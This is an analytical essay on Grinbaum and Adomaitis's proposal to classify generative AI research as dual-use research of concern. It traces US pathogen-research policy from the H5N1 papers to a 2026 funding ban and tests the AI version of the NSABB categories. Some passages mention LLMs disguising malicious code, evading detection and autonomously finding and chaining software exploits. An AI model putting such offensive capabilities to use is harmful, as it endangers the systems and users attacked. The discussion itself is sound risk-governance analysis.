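# Grinbaum and Adomaitis on generative AI as dual-use research of concern

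## The article and what it means by dual use

Dual use research of concern (DURC) is research that gets special review because others could reasonably be expected to use its results directly to cause serious harm. US science advisers developed the category for biology in the 2000s, with dangerous pathogens in mind. Its best-known cases involve gain-of-function research, which gives a biological agent new or stronger properties, such as easier spread between mammals. In "Dual use concerns of generative AI and large language models" (*Journal of Responsible Innovation*, 2024), Alexei Grinbaum and Laurynas Adomaitis propose extending the category to generative AI, which produces text, images or code. They write mainly about large language models (LLMs), which developers train on large amounts of text to produce text and code.

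Grinbaum and Adomaitis argue that "powerful generative AI research", including research on LLMs, should count as dual-use research of concern (DURC). They do not want a ban, and they note that biologists continued gain-of-function research under the DURC label. In their view, the label made people in biology more aware of risks and guided them towards safer practice, and they expect it to do much the same in AI. Voluntary commitments or an industry body might be enough, without strict regulation. They also see symbolic value in classing LLMs as DURC, because it would publicly acknowledge how much the technology matters to society.

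The argument rests mainly on access to capable models and their potential misuse. By 2023 researchers at Stanford had built Alpaca, a capable model that was cheap to reproduce, and Meta had released LLaMA-2 as an open-weight model, meaning that anyone can download its trained parameters, run it and modify it. LLaMA-2 is a foundation model, a large general model that is costly to train and that others adapt to many uses. The Stanford team made Alpaca by adapting the first LLaMA. Potential misuse includes familiar harms (fraud, disinformation, help with cyberattacks) and others that nobody has yet foreseen. Grinbaum and Adomaitis reason from the history of biology to a set of recommendations, without reporting experiments or analysing data. Their recommendations include red-teaming, which is testing a model by trying to make it behave harmfully, and watermarks, which are hidden statistical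 patterns that let software recognise content as machine-made.

### Authors and versions

Grinbaum is a physicist with a background in quantum information theory who now writes on the ethics of emerging technologies. He works at CEA-Saclay, a centre of the French atomic energy commission, and chairs its ethics committee for digital technologies. He also sits on France's national digital ethics committee, where he was co-rapporteur for opinions on chatbots and on generative AI. In 2019 he co-wrote *Recherches duales à risque* with Korn, Pironneau and colleagues, a report on risky dual-use biological research for France's advisory council on biosecurity. Adomaitis earned a doctorate in philosophy in Pisa and worked on AI ethics at the cybersecurity company Nord Security before joining CEA as a postdoctoral researcher.

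Adomaitis conceived the sections that make the case for the analogy by explaining DURC and applying it to AI. Grinbaum conceived the sections on recommendations and on the analogy's benefits and limitations. Each edited the other's sections, and they shared the rest of the work equally.

Grinbaum and Adomaitis posted a first preprint on 13 May 2023, about seven weeks after the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit organisation, called for a pause on training models more powerful than OpenAI's GPT-4. They posted a revised version on 23 December, and the journal published the article in January 2024. Between the two preprint versions, the US president signed an executive order on AI, governments issued the Bletchley Declaration at a summit in Britain, and EU negotiators agreed on the AI Act. Grinbaum and Adomaitis cited all three in the revision and added a section on sharing responsibility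 among developers, users and others, along with comparisons with kitchen knives and nuclear energy.

The thesis of the first version was that "certain" generative AI research belonged under DURC. The revision changed "certain" to "powerful", which at least suggests a criterion. But Grinbaum and Adomaitis set no threshold of power, and the word fits poorly with their worry about access, which concerns small, cheap models. Elsewhere in the article they drop the qualifier and conclude that LLM and generative AI research as such can count as DURC. A reader could not tell whether the proposal covers a particular project.

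### Three senses of "dual use"

The phrase "dual use" has at least three meanings. In the widest sense, it covers any technology that people could use for good or bad purposes. In export law, it covers goods with both civil and military uses. In the literature on risky biology, it refers to research that could bring large benefits but also carries large risks.

Grinbaum and Adomaitis reject the widest sense of dual use with the example of the kitchen knife. Kitchen knives are necessary everyday tools, but they also account for at least half of knife crimes. If the possibility of bad use were enough, they would be a dual use technology, along with most other things in a household. Grinbaum and Adomaitis add that it would be very strange to hold the manufacturer of the knife responsible for a stabbing. An ethical analysis has to establish what an innovator is answerable for, and the possibility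 of misuse alone is not enough to determine that.

Grinbaum and Adomaitis suggest narrowing the concept by requiring "a demonstrable potential for large-scale harm" through malevolent or negligent use. They illustrate this with the history of biological warfare. Before the First World War, armies used disease only sporadically, by poisoning wells, throwing diseased corpses into besieged cities or handing out infected blankets. Later research on anthrax, typhoid, cholera and botulinum toxin showed that such agents could cause large-scale harm, and this prospect led to an international convention against biological weapons.

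This is an improvement, although "large-scale" needs interpreting. Kitchen knives do a great deal of harm in total. They are presumably excluded because one person with one knife can hurt only a few people, so the relevant scale is how much harm a single misuser can do. A pandemic virus easily qualifies. A language model that writes fraudulent emails may also qualify, because it lets one person send a very large number of them, even though each does limited harm. Grinbaum and Adomaitis do not distinguish between these two routes to large-scale harm. The second is harder to demonstrate in advance because it depends on how many people use the tool and how well their targets defend themselves.

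The civil-military sense is older and well established in law. The US National Research Council's *Biotechnology Research in an Age of Terrorism* (2004), known as the Fink Report after its chair, the geneticist Gerald Fink, attributes this sense to the language of arms control. It also describes a dilemma particular to the life sciences, where techniques used in medicine could also be used in a weapons programme. The two senses cover different things. Korn and colleagues observe that military use of dual use goods is usually legitimate, and becomes illegitimate when it serves prohibited weapons or terrorism. An engineer who adapts civilian electronics for an army is not necessarily doing anything wrong.

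Grinbaum and Adomaitis choose the third sense, high risk combined with high benefit, because recent work on DURC uses it and because the military uses of AI already have a large literature, while the DURC aspects of generative AI had received little analysis. A better reason is that only the third sense takes the benefits into account. Deciding whether to stop dangerous research is difficult only when the same project may also yield a vaccine or, in the case of AI, a useful general tool.

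### The definition and its source

Grinbaum and Adomaitis use what they call the most commonly accepted definition of DURC, which they credit to the Fink Report. It describes research that "could reasonably lead to knowledge, products or technologies that could be directly diverted", and lists threats to public health, the environment and national security, among other things.

The attribution to the Fink Report is doubtful. The phrasing matches a definition that the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB), a US government advisory panel, adopted in 2007, three years after the report. Korn and colleagues print a French version under the heading of the Fink Report, but they note that it directly transcribes the NSABB's text and give the English original in a footnote. They also describe the definition as a matter of consensus, much as Grinbaum and Adomaitis do. Someone appears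 to have translated the French version back into English and kept the heading.

| Element | Grinbaum and Adomaitis | Korn and colleagues | NSABB, 2007 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basis | "state of the art and knowledge" | "l'état de l'art et des connaissances" | "based on current understanding" |
| Likelihood | "could reasonably lead to" | "pourrait raisonnablement conduire à" | "can be reasonably anticipated to provide" |
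| Misuse | "directly diverted" | "directement détournés" | "directly misapplied by others" |
| Link to the threat | "and/or pose a threat" | "et/ou poser une menace" | "to pose a threat" |

Most of the differences are harmless, but the last one, "and/or", changes which research qualifies. The NSABB's wording requires the threat to come from misuse by other people. With "and/or", research can also qualify because it is dangerous in itself, for instance through a laboratory accident. The French working group wanted this result; Korn and colleagues explicitly include projects whose accidents would have unacceptable consequences, even without malicious intent. Taken literally, however, "and/or" also admits any result that someone could divert, even if it poses no threat, so the definition would again cover things like a kitchen knife. Grinbaum and Adomaitis can hardly have meant this, since they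 also require large-scale harm, which excludes such cases.

The definition matters to their argument because, as they read it, it does not confine DURC to biology. They write that the dilemma of large risks and large benefits is not exclusive to chemistry or biology and can arise in AI. They read the sentence correctly, since it opens with "research" and names no field. The French report even includes a case outside biology, in which a research team wanted to identify the structural weak points of buildings open to the public. The team went ahead despite warnings about what disclosure might lead to, and was refused publication. Korn and colleagues treat the project as a clear instance of risky dual use research.

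The institutions behind the definition were nevertheless concerned with biology from the start. The NSABB's 2004 charter, quoted in the Congressional Research Service's *Oversight of Dual-Use Biological Research*, covers "biological research with legitimate scientific purpose". The Fink committee's list of experiments of concern, as summarized by the National Academies, deals only with microbes, though the committee expected later reviewers to extend it to other threats arising from rapid changes in biology. By the time Grinbaum and Adomaitis wrote, US policy had put the limit into the definition. Vanderbilt University's guide for investigators, *Biomaterials Research Subject to NSABB* (2024), reproduces the government's wording, which begins "Life sciences research that". In later definitions given by the University of Illinois, "dual use research" is general, but DURC is again restricted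 to the life sciences.

Grinbaum and Adomaitis are therefore proposing to widen the category to include AI, which needs an argument beyond the definition's wording. Apart from national security, the definition covers threats to people's health, crops, animals and the environment, all of which a pathogen could harm. An AI system that helped someone make a biological weapon would easily fit. Disinformation fits only if one stretches "national security" to include it, and biased or insulting output, which they also count among the risks of LLMs, barely fits.

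The word "reasonably" raises a further difficulty. Just before stating their thesis, Grinbaum and Adomaitis appeal to "unknown unknowns", misuses that no present assessment foresees, and call them more concerning than the known ones. They may be right to worry, and these unknown dangers may be a good reason to monitor LLMs after release. But DURC review depends on what reviewers can reasonably anticipate, which excludes misuses that nobody can foresee. Unknown dangers are therefore a poor reason to classify research as DURC.

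### How far the term stretches

The bioethicist Julian Koplin had reached a similar view of text generators in *Dual-use implications of AI text generation* (2023), most of which he wrote before the release of ChatGPT. He worried about cheaply produced fake news, floods of posts that simulate public support for a cause, and careless use that fills the internet with unreliable text. He also raised an objection to his own proposal, that calling text generators dual use might stretch the term. Dual-use problems in nuclear physics and the life sciences involve terrorism and mass death, and machine-written propaganda may seem mild by comparison.

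Koplin answers that the degree of harm matters more than the mechanism that produces it, because a definition tied to particular microbes or chemicals would miss equally dangerous work in other fields. He grants that the term stops being useful if it covers every technology with a remote risk of misuse, but argues that text generators qualify because they threaten people's autonomy and the working of democracies.

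The principle seems sound, and it makes the case for AI depend on evidence about the size of the harm. Koplin's evidence was thin. He cites a survey by Kreps and McCain (2019) in which 500 people each read one of four news stories about the seizure of a North Korean ship. Between 58 and 72 per cent found the three stories written by GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, credible, against 83 per cent for the *New York Times* original. The survey shows that even a weak model could write a believable article, but not that such articles change votes or damage institutions, which the argument about democracy requires.

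Koplin is also more cautious than Grinbaum and Adomaitis about what should be done. He uses the biological literature to map possible interventions, from educating researchers and ethics review to teaching the public to recognise fake news, but recommends no particular course. Grinbaum and Adomaitis want to adopt the DURC label itself, together with a version of the seven categories that the NSABB used to apply it. Their argument also relies on unforeseen misuse, whereas the account of dual use that Koplin sets out covers malevolence and culpable negligence but excludes accidents that nobody could have foreseen.

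Both papers assume that a technology can be dual use. Hähnel (2024), in *Conceptualizing dual use*, which cites them both, asks what kind of property this would be. Determinists hold that the potential for misuse is built into the object. Intentionalists hold that it depends on what a user means to do, so any harmless thing can become a weapon. Hähnel prefers a social contextualist view, in which it arises from the relations among those who make, exchange and use the thing. His example is a pattern-recognition algorithm, which could select military targets or, once adapted, identify cancer cells. He objects to official lists of dual use goods because, if potential for risk were enough, knives and computers would be on them.

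Grinbaum and Adomaitis lean towards the first view when they write that the potential for misuse "is always present in the model itself". In their section on shared responsibility they lean towards the third, and want to spread the burden over everyone who contributes to a harmful outcome. The two views are compatible if the model makes misuse possible and people determine how it is used. Hähnel similarly says that a good can become dual use only if it is predisposed to both good and bad results and a user intends to misuse it. His second condition is hard to apply in advance review, because a committee examining a proposal has no actual misuser to assess and must judge what the results would allow someone to do.

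Hähnel's distinction between two kinds of risk further complicates the NSABB's definition, which covers results that others could misapply "directly". First-order risks arise when someone misuses the thing itself, and higher-order risks arise when it helps people obtain or invent other dangerous things. He thinks LLMs carry both kinds, and that the higher-order kind is largely unfamiliar from earlier technologies because nobody knows in detail what people might build with a model's help. A model that explains how to make a weapon, or writes the program that designs one, is at least one step removed from the harm. The definition was written for biology and was not meant to settle whether that step disqualifies the model.

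## The influenza experiments and the rules they led to

Most of the precedents in the article come from influenza research. Grinbaum and Adomaitis date the current debate on dual-use biology to 2005, when scientists reconstructed the virus that caused the 1918 pandemic. The Fink Report and the NSABB's charter came a year earlier, but the reconstruction was an early test for the new board.

### The 1918 virus and the bird flu papers

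Scientists at the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) rebuilt the 1918 virus to find out why it had spread so quickly and killed an estimated 50 million people. The results appeared in *Science* and *Nature* in October 2005, after the NSABB had unanimously endorsed publication. In *Unmasking the 1918 Influenza Virus*, Fauci and Gerberding (2005), who headed the national infectious disease institute and the CDC, defended the decision to publish. They expected the findings to help scientists notice dangerous changes in H5N1, a bird flu virus then circulating in Asia, and considered the benefits certain and the risks theoretical.

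Grinbaum and Adomaitis are more suspicious. By their account, the scientists first presented the work as driven by historical curiosity, and only late in revision added a statement that its fundamental purpose was to protect public health. The late addition suggests how easily researchers can attach a general promise of health benefits to a project. It does not prove that the purpose was an afterthought, and health officials made the same case publicly that week.

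The bird flu experiments caused a much larger dispute. H5N1 had killed more than half of the few people known to have caught it, but it did not spread between people. Two teams with US government funding, led by Ron Fouchier in the Netherlands and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin, wanted to know whether it could start to do so. Each produced a virus that spread through the air between ferrets, which scientists commonly use to model human influenza. *Principals, Agents, and the Intersection between Scientists and Policy-Makers* quotes Fouchier calling his "probably one of the most dangerous viruses you can make".

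In December 2011 the NSABB voted unanimously against publishing either paper in full. According to *Biosafety, biosecurity, and bioethics*, the board thought the benefits for science and public health were too small to justify the risk of misuse. *A bio-objects approach to biosecurity* describes the plan to publish the papers without the details needed to repeat the experiments, and to give those details to certain authorised researchers.

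In March 2012 the board considered revised versions of the papers and reversed itself, unanimously for Kawaoka's and by 12 votes to 6 for Fouchier's. Both papers appeared that year. The board could only advise the government and had no legal power over the journals, so strictly speaking there were no publication restrictions, although Grinbaum and Adomaitis write of restrictions that lasted a few months.

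### A voluntary moratorium and a funding pause

The article moves quickly from the H5N1 dispute to a "research moratorium" and then to a federal funding freeze. These were separate events with different causes. Epstein (2025) sets out the sequence in *The Evolution of United States Governance Policies for Research Using Pathogens*.

In January 2012 Fouchier, Kawaoka and 37 colleagues agreed to a voluntary 60-day moratorium on any work that would make H5N1 more transmissible in mammals. They extended it several times and ended it in January 2013, by which time US health officials had drafted rules for funding such work.

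On 17 October 2014, the White House paused federal funding for projects that researchers could reasonably expect to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more harmful or more transmissible in mammals. Agency heads could exempt urgent work. The pause followed a series of accidents in federal laboratories, where staff had shipped live anthrax by mistake, found forgotten vials of smallpox virus, and contaminated a mild flu strain with H5N1. The accidents showed that even leading laboratories made serious errors, though none involved enhancing a virus.

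In a November 2023 talk with the article's title, *Dual Use Concerns of Generative AI and Large Language Models*, Adomaitis and Grinbaum (2023) call this pause a "moratorium", which is misleading because it did not cover privately funded work. They also date the NSABB's guidelines to May 2015, but the board delivered its gain-of-function recommendations in May 2016, and the seven categories they show next go back to 2007.

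In January 2017 the White House science office specified the kind of review a department would need before it could end its pause on funding. In December the health department adopted such a review, the P3CO (Potential Pandemic Pathogen Care and Oversight) framework, and ended the pause for its own grants. The pause continued for departments that had no equivalent review.

Grinbaum and Adomaitis call P3CO the US framework on DURC, but the government had separate DURC policies, issued in 2012 and 2014. Those policies covered seven kinds of experimental result involving any of 15 named pathogens and toxins. P3CO was narrower, applying only to enhanced pathogens likely to spread uncontrollably among people and to cause serious illness or death. Reviewers had to consider eight criteria, including whether the benefits justified the risks, whether a safer method existed, and whether the pathogen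 was a credible source of a future pandemic.

In seven years the health department reviewed four proposals under P3CO. It approved two with changes, funded only the parts of a third that fell outside the framework, and rejected the fourth. Yet 63 of 361 biosafety professionals said in a survey that their institutions did research that might create such pathogens. Epstein concludes that either the respondents misunderstood the definition or the framework missed most of the research it was meant to cover. Either way, P3CO does not seem to be strong evidence for Grinbaum and Adomaitis's view that special review made biologists more aware of risks.

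### From review to prohibition

In May 2024 the White House merged the DURC and P3CO rules into one policy. The epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch, a longtime critic of the earlier rules, gave it an A minus and told Zimmer and Mueller (2024), of *The New York Times*, that it was much clearer. In May 2025, the month the policy was due to take effect, President Trump signed an executive order that called for an end to "dangerous gain-of-function research" and for a new policy. That July the National Institutes of Health (NIH) suspended 40 projects. According to Reason (2025), even critics of gain-of-function research faulted the list because it included work on bacteria and fungi that posed little risk to the public.

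The U.S. Government's *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), dated 20 July, replaces DURC review altogether. It bars federal funding for work with a biological agent that seeks, achieves or has a substantial risk of achieving any of seven outcomes, if the work could also have serious consequences for society. The outcomes closely follow the NSABB's 2007 categories, which had served as grounds for closer review. The new list drops some of the NSABB's qualifications, including an exception for work that disrupts immunity but has a clinical or agricultural justification. Projects that might produce one of the outcomes go to a single independent body, which must be satisfied that they will not.

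The policy's treatment of computational research is the part most relevant to the proposal to extend DURC to AI. The policy does not prohibit purely computational research, even when scientists use software to design new biological agents, unless the work involves an "entity of concern", such as a listed foreign institution. It applies once someone proposes to make the agent. The government chose to monitor developments where AI and biology meet, and the White House science office is to convene a group to do so. Zimmer and Mueller (2022) reported that the NSABB had already discussed software that might work out how to make a pathogen spread faster. The government's decision covers only AI in biology and leaves open how a government should treat models that write disinformation or help with cyberattacks.

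Grinbaum and Adomaitis discuss chemistry only briefly, citing Urbina and colleagues (2022), who found that a model for designing drugs could also generate toxic molecules.

Scientists' main complaint about the 2026 policy is its wording. Lipsitch told Reardon (2026), in *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews*, that agencies could apply it too permissively or too restrictively. The biosecurity expert Gigi Gronvall thought it was meant to chill all research on infectious disease. The American Society for Microbiology (ASM, 2026) objected to the broad definitions and warned that shutting down the research they cover would weaken the response to outbreaks.

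The suspended projects partly support these worries. About half concern tuberculosis, which spreads slowly and is treatable with antibiotics, according to Huxiu's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), a Chinese translation of the report in *Science*. Others study antibodies and do not use pathogens directly.

According to NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), projects that the NIH has flagged stay paused until the review body exists and agencies have issued guidance. Counting from the policy's date, the body was due by 18 October 2026 and the guidance by 17 November, though the *Science* report gives 26 October for the body. One section of the policy allows 120 days for the guidance and another allows 180. Universities and other institutions have until mid-January 2027 to set up their own review committees.

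### Openness

Grinbaum and Adomaitis worry that DURC rules could obstruct the online publication of AI models, and that compliance would burden less established research teams most. They want to keep any limits on openness to a minimum. The bird flu case partly supports them, because the attempt to withhold details failed within about three months. Fauci and Gerberding had also argued in 2005 that anyone with the will and means could already use the techniques behind the 1918 work.

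Publishing a model differs from publishing a paper, however. A reader of the H5N1 papers would still have needed a laboratory, materials and considerable skill. Anyone with suitable hardware can run an open-weight model, and its developer cannot recall the copies, so a mistaken release is harder to correct. AI developers can also let people use a model through a controlled service without giving them its parameters. The journals had no such option, since anyone authorised to read the full H5N1 papers would have learned everything in them, and so the failure to redact those papers is a poor guide to whether restrictions on models can work.

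### Wording that a laboratory can apply

Grinbaum and Adomaitis blame vague language for the NSABB's failure to have a lasting effect on science. They say that, under the guidelines, scientists were supposed to consider scenarios that were "credible", "realistic" or "plausible", and also ones that were "highly unlikely but still credible", across fourteen categories of damage. They think such terms suit regulators and courts better than working biologists.

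The phrase "reasonably anticipated", which set the scope of the later policies, drew similar complaints. Some researchers objected that nobody can know a new pathogen's properties in advance, because if they could, the experiment would be unnecessary. Epstein replies that any review before an experiment has to rely on anticipation, and that it makes no sense to finish a project to learn whether anyone should have started it.

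Under the 2024 policy, an outcome counts if relevant experts would expect it with more than trivial likelihood, but not if they would think it possible but highly unlikely. The 2026 policy keeps this test for the phrase "has the potential". On paper, the US rules now exclude the far-fetched scenarios that Grinbaum and Adomaitis complained about. The rest of the policy is much looser, relying on "substantial risk" and on "significant negative societal consequences", which can include losses in agricultural trade. Scientists who fail to recognise and report prohibited research, even if the result was unexpected, may lose federal funding for up to five years, so they have good reason to avoid research close to what the policy prohibits.

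A committee reviewing AI research would have the same difficulty, since developers cannot fully predict what a model will be able to do before they train it. But developers can test a finished model before releasing it, whereas a pandemic virus is dangerous as soon as it exists. That advantage is smaller if the developer's own use of the model is dangerous, or if someone steals the model.

### Disputed benefits

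Weighing risks against benefits is central to DURC, and Grinbaum and Adomaitis concede that interested parties can manipulate the result. In their talk, they quote Lord May, a former president of the Royal Society, who called the bird flu work "absolutely crazy". The NSABB reached opposite conclusions within four months. During the funding pause, the government commissioned a full analysis of risks and benefits. A contractor delivered it in 2016, and experts continued to disagree.

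Epstein puts more weight on a criterion that requires less calculation, which he calls the "No Blue Sky" principle. From 2013, US rules allowed researchers to create an enhanced pathogen only if something like it could plausibly cause an outbreak anyway. Without this principle, a researcher can claim that fundamental knowledge might one day be valuable enough to justify almost any risk. Epstein was surprised that the 2024 policy dropped it. An AI version might permit a dangerous capability only if it would soon appear elsewhere, but competing developers could nearly always say that it would.

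Weighing harms against benefits may be even harder for AI. Grinbaum and Adomaitis point to an analysis that lists 21 types of harm from language models, while the benefits are difficult to quantify because the models have no specific purpose. They suggest supplementing the calculation with virtue ethics, which would consider the desires and ambitions of individual scientists. A review committee seems unlikely to use this approach. Lord May thought the scientists' ambition was the source of the danger.

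The ban in the 2026 policy still depends on the disputed judgment of whether benefits outweigh risks. The policy begins with the assertion that the benefits of some research clearly do not outweigh the risks. But under a footnote to its definition, readers are to weigh possible contributions to medical countermeasures against the harm as part of deciding whether the ban applies.

### Freedom of research and private money

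Grinbaum and Adomaitis describe freedom of research, which the German and Austrian constitutions protect, as a permanent counterweight to DURC. US policy has largely avoided direct conflict by attaching conditions to grants, which leaves scientists free to look for other funding. Rules that bind everyone would be harder to defend. Epstein warns that courts might reject a subjective definition of dangerous pathogens if researchers could not tell what it allowed. A university scientist studying language models could raise the same objection. A company that sells a model has a weaker claim to academic freedom, since manufacturers in many industries accept safety rules.

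The most serious limitation of DURC rules for AI is their dependence on grants. Grinbaum and Adomaitis acknowledge that large developers rely on private money and that DURC would lack "teeth". They add that development is spread across many countries, so rules in one may not prevent misuse in another.

Private funding had already created gaps in the oversight of biology research. In 2022, Boston University said that federal rules did not cover one of its pathogen studies because the study had no federal funding, according to Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health's *Questions grow over rules governing risky pathogen research*. The 2026 policy acknowledges that stopping all such work would require further legislation.

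The policy also affects some research that federal grants do not fund. Institutions that receive federal money for life sciences must report relevant privately funded work every year. Institutions without such money risk losing eligibility for future funding and contracts if they ignore the rules. Grinbaum and Adomaitis do not consider this pressure. A government could put similar conditions in its contracts for AI systems, but a developer with no interest in government business could ignore them. Binding that developer would require a law, which would not need to use the DURC label.

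### Asilomar and the call to pause AI

Grinbaum and Adomaitis compare the 2023 call for a pause on AI training with the moratorium on genetic engineering, which they wrongly say the Asilomar conference proposed in 1975. The biochemist Paul Berg and colleagues called for the moratorium in July 1974, and the conference, held in California the following February, ended it by agreeing on safety conditions for most of the work. NIH guidelines followed and have remained in use for nearly 50 years. In August 2026 NIH's *Request for Comment* (2026) proposed replacing them with a policy covering all biohazards.

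The AI pause never began. In their talk, Adomaitis and Grinbaum give five reasons:

- Generative models have no specific purpose.
- Experts dispute the risks and benefits.
- Nobody can realistically evaluate risks far into the future.
- Laboratories can hardly apply the language of policy.
- Developers do not depend on government support.

Three of these factors do little to explain the difference, because biologists also faced disputed benefits, uncertain long-term risks and vague rules, and they still stopped work in 2012. The lack of a specific purpose may have mattered more, because the bird flu moratorium covered a narrow class of experiments that any virologist could recognise, while "more powerful than GPT-4" described a general ability.

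Private funding explains why the US government could not repeat its pause of 2014, but the moratoria of 1974 and 2012 were voluntary and did not depend on control of grants. The main difference seems to be who made the request, which the talk omits. In 1974 and 2012 leading researchers in the field agreed to stop their own experiments. In 2023 a non-profit organisation asked competing companies to stop theirs, and a company that complied alone would have risked falling behind.

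The five reasons also create a problem for the article, because it lists nearly the same points as limitations of DURC. If they explain why developers ignored a call to pause, they are also reasons to expect developers to ignore a DURC label.

### The symbolic value of the label

Grinbaum and Adomaitis see symbolic and political value in the label despite all these limitations. They add that it would provide a setting for anticipating the effects of LLMs and dealing with conflicts.

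The influenza case gives some support to the idea that the DURC label can be useful as a symbol. The NSABB had no power over the bird flu papers, yet the dispute drew worldwide attention to a gap in US policy, and the government issued its first DURC policy in the same month as the board's second vote. But that policy had a definition, a list of pathogens and funding agencies that could refuse a grant. A symbol was also less necessary for AI, since the official measures from late 2023 that Grinbaum and Adomaitis cite all came about without the label.

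Political attention can also make a term less useful. At a Senate hearing in July 2021, Senator Rand Paul and Fauci shouted at each other over whether the NIH had funded "gain-of-function" research in Wuhan. As Epstein explains, Paul meant any work that made a virus more harmful, while Fauci meant only work that required P3CO review. The 2017 and 2024 policies largely avoided the phrase because it was so ambiguous. It returned in the 2025 order with the word "dangerous" in front, and the NIH then used it to suspend studies of tuberculosis and antibodies. "DURC" never became a political slogan, but it easily could if it were applied to generative AI as Grinbaum and Adomaitis propose. That field is much larger and more contested, and they value the label partly for its political effect but don't say which projects it covers.

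## The seven biological categories rewritten for language models

Grinbaum and Adomaitis base much of their proposal to extend DURC to AI on a table that pairs each of the NSABB's seven categories with a version they wrote for generative AI.

| Biological category | Version for generative AI | How close the match is |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Makes an agent or toxin more harmful | People can use LLMs for disinformation, deepfakes and cyberattacks, or to improve attacks of their own | Close where a model strengthens an attack |
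| 2. Disrupts immunity or the effect of a vaccine | LLMs have outpaced fact-checking and other countermeasures; they also insert errors that are hard to spot | Close for countermeasures, loose for errors |
| 3. Helps an agent resist treatment or evade detection | LLMs behave in unpredictable or undetectable ways; developers release them with too little protection against copying and data extraction | Partial |
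| 4. Makes an agent more stable, transmissible or easy to spread | LLMs can disguise malicious code or intent, and produce toxic or false text faster than people can control it | Close for speed; disguise belongs in row 3 |
| 5. Changes which hosts an agent can infect | Individuals can cheaply replicate a foundation model, so more people can carry out attacks | Loose |
| 6. Makes a population more susceptible | People and professions come to rely on LLMs, and trust in information sources declines | Fairly close |
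| 7. Creates a new agent or revives an extinct one | LLMs can develop new abilities that lead to new harms, and can automate cyberattacks | Close for new attacks; nothing corresponds to revival |

Evading detection has the clearest digital equivalent. Malicious code that a security scanner misses is much like a virus that a diagnostic test misses, because in both cases defenders respond too late. Oddly, Grinbaum and Adomaitis put this example beside transmissibility. Their entry for resistance and detection instead covers unpredictable behaviour and weak protection against people who copy a model or extract information from it. When someone copies a model or extracts information from it, the model is the target of an attack, unlike a pathogen that resists drugs.

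A pathogen's host range is the set of species it can infect, but Grinbaum and Adomaitis's entry for this category concerns the number of possible attackers rather than the range of victims. A closer equivalent would be a model that adapts malware to more operating systems or translates a scam into more languages.

The entry on susceptibility is a better match, because people who depend on a model are more exposed when someone abuses it. But this dependence grows as people adopt the technology, and no single research project causes it, so a committee reviewing a proposal would have little to examine.

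### Natural pathogens and artificial models

Grinbaum and Adomaitis anticipate an objection to the whole comparison. Dangerous pathogens usually exist in nature and act independently of people, whereas AI systems are human products and count as agents only because users see them that way. The two kinds of risk might therefore have different sources. They reply that the engineered H5N1 strains did not exist in nature either.

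This answers the point about origins but not the one about independence. An engineered virus that escapes can spread on its own, while a language model needs a computer to run on and, in most cases of misuse, a malicious user. The gap has narrowed since 2023. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes AI agents that act with limited human oversight, which makes it harder for people to intervene before a failure causes harm.

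Biologists also have a natural baseline. They call a modified virus "more transmissible" if it spreads more easily than the strain they started with. Grinbaum and Adomaitis name no such baseline for a language model, which is the main weakness of their table.

### Testing the table as a filter

Criteria for special review are useful only if most research doesn't meet them. Pannu, Bloomfield and colleagues (2025), in *Dual-use capabilities of concern of biological AI models*, note that scientists can do almost all biological research at minimal risk to society. The NSABB's categories can pick out the exceptions because they describe what an experiment would change or create. Most of the AI versions describe what LLMs in general can do, or what happens when many people use them, so whether a project meets these criteria hardly depends on the project itself.

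A developer might train a small language model only to correct spelling and offer it as a free download. Grinbaum and Adomaitis presumably did not have such a model in mind, but they set no threshold that would exclude it.

The other is Claude Mythos Preview, a general-purpose model that the AI company Anthropic restricted in April 2026 because of its hacking ability. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the model had found thousands of serious vulnerabilities, nearly all without human guidance, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One had gone unnoticed for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system with a reputation for security. In Linux, the model combined several flaws into an attack that gave an ordinary user complete control of the machine.

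| Category | Spell-checker | Claude Mythos Preview | Does the row separate them? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Harmful consequences | Slightly: it can tidy up a fraudulent email | Yes: it can write working attacks | Only by degree |
| 2. Immunity | Yes: it can "correct" a drug's name to the wrong word | Yes: it finds flaws that existing defences missed | No |
| 3. Resistance and detection | Yes: anyone can copy it | Partly: it is hard to control, but its developer withheld it | Barely, and in the wrong direction |
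| 4. Transmissibility | Hardly: it only corrects what people write | Yes: a model this good at coding could presumably disguise malicious code | Yes |
| 5. Host range | Yes: an individual could build one | No: few organisations could train one | Yes, in the wrong direction |
| 6. Susceptibility | Yes: many writers rely on spell-checkers | Hardly: few organisations had access at first | Yes, in the wrong direction |
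| 7. New agent | No | Yes: it devises new attacks | Yes |

Only the rows on transmissibility and new agents clearly separate the models in the right direction, both because of cyberattacks. The rows on host range and susceptibility make the spell-checker look more worrying, because under them a model counts as less of a concern if it is expensive and little used. At its launch, Mythos Preview was available to Anthropic's 11 partner organisations and just over 40 others.

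Grinbaum and Adomaitis don't specify how many rows a project must meet to require special review. Under the 2026 US policy on biology, a single outcome can be enough to bring research within the ban. Applying the same threshold here would mean reviewing the spell-checker too.

Reviewers could fix much of the table by asking what a model adds to what people can already do. Pannu and colleagues recommend this comparison for biological risks, with existing tools such as search engines as the baseline. By that standard, the spell-checker adds almost nothing to fraud. Anthropic reports that the latest models have sharply reduced the cost, effort and expertise needed to find and exploit software flaws, so Mythos Preview adds a great deal to hacking. The host-range row would also work better if it measured how much less skill an attacker needs with the model, instead of how cheaply someone could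 build it.

Even a repaired table would leave out the benefits, which Grinbaum and Adomaitis concede are hard to weigh. They cite Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, who admitted that he had built a business around a technology that nobody had developed to solve a particular problem. The benefits of a spell-checker are easy to describe, but with Mythos Preview, the benefit and the danger both come from its ability to find flaws, which defenders can fix and attackers can exploit.

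Anthropic responded by choosing who could use the model. It committed up to $100 million in usage credits so that the chosen organisations could secure their software, and in October 2026 it introduced three tiers of access for security professionals who qualify. The balance of risk and benefit depended largely on who had the model, and reviewers who looked only at the research would miss this.

### Who can replicate a foundation model

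The host-range row depends on the factual claim that individuals and the smallest organisations can replicate a foundation model. Grinbaum and Adomaitis also rely on this claim when they contrast LLMs with nuclear technology. They argue that harmful use of nuclear science requires a determined government and rare materials that international bodies monitor, whereas companies and even individual researchers can develop LLMs more and more easily.

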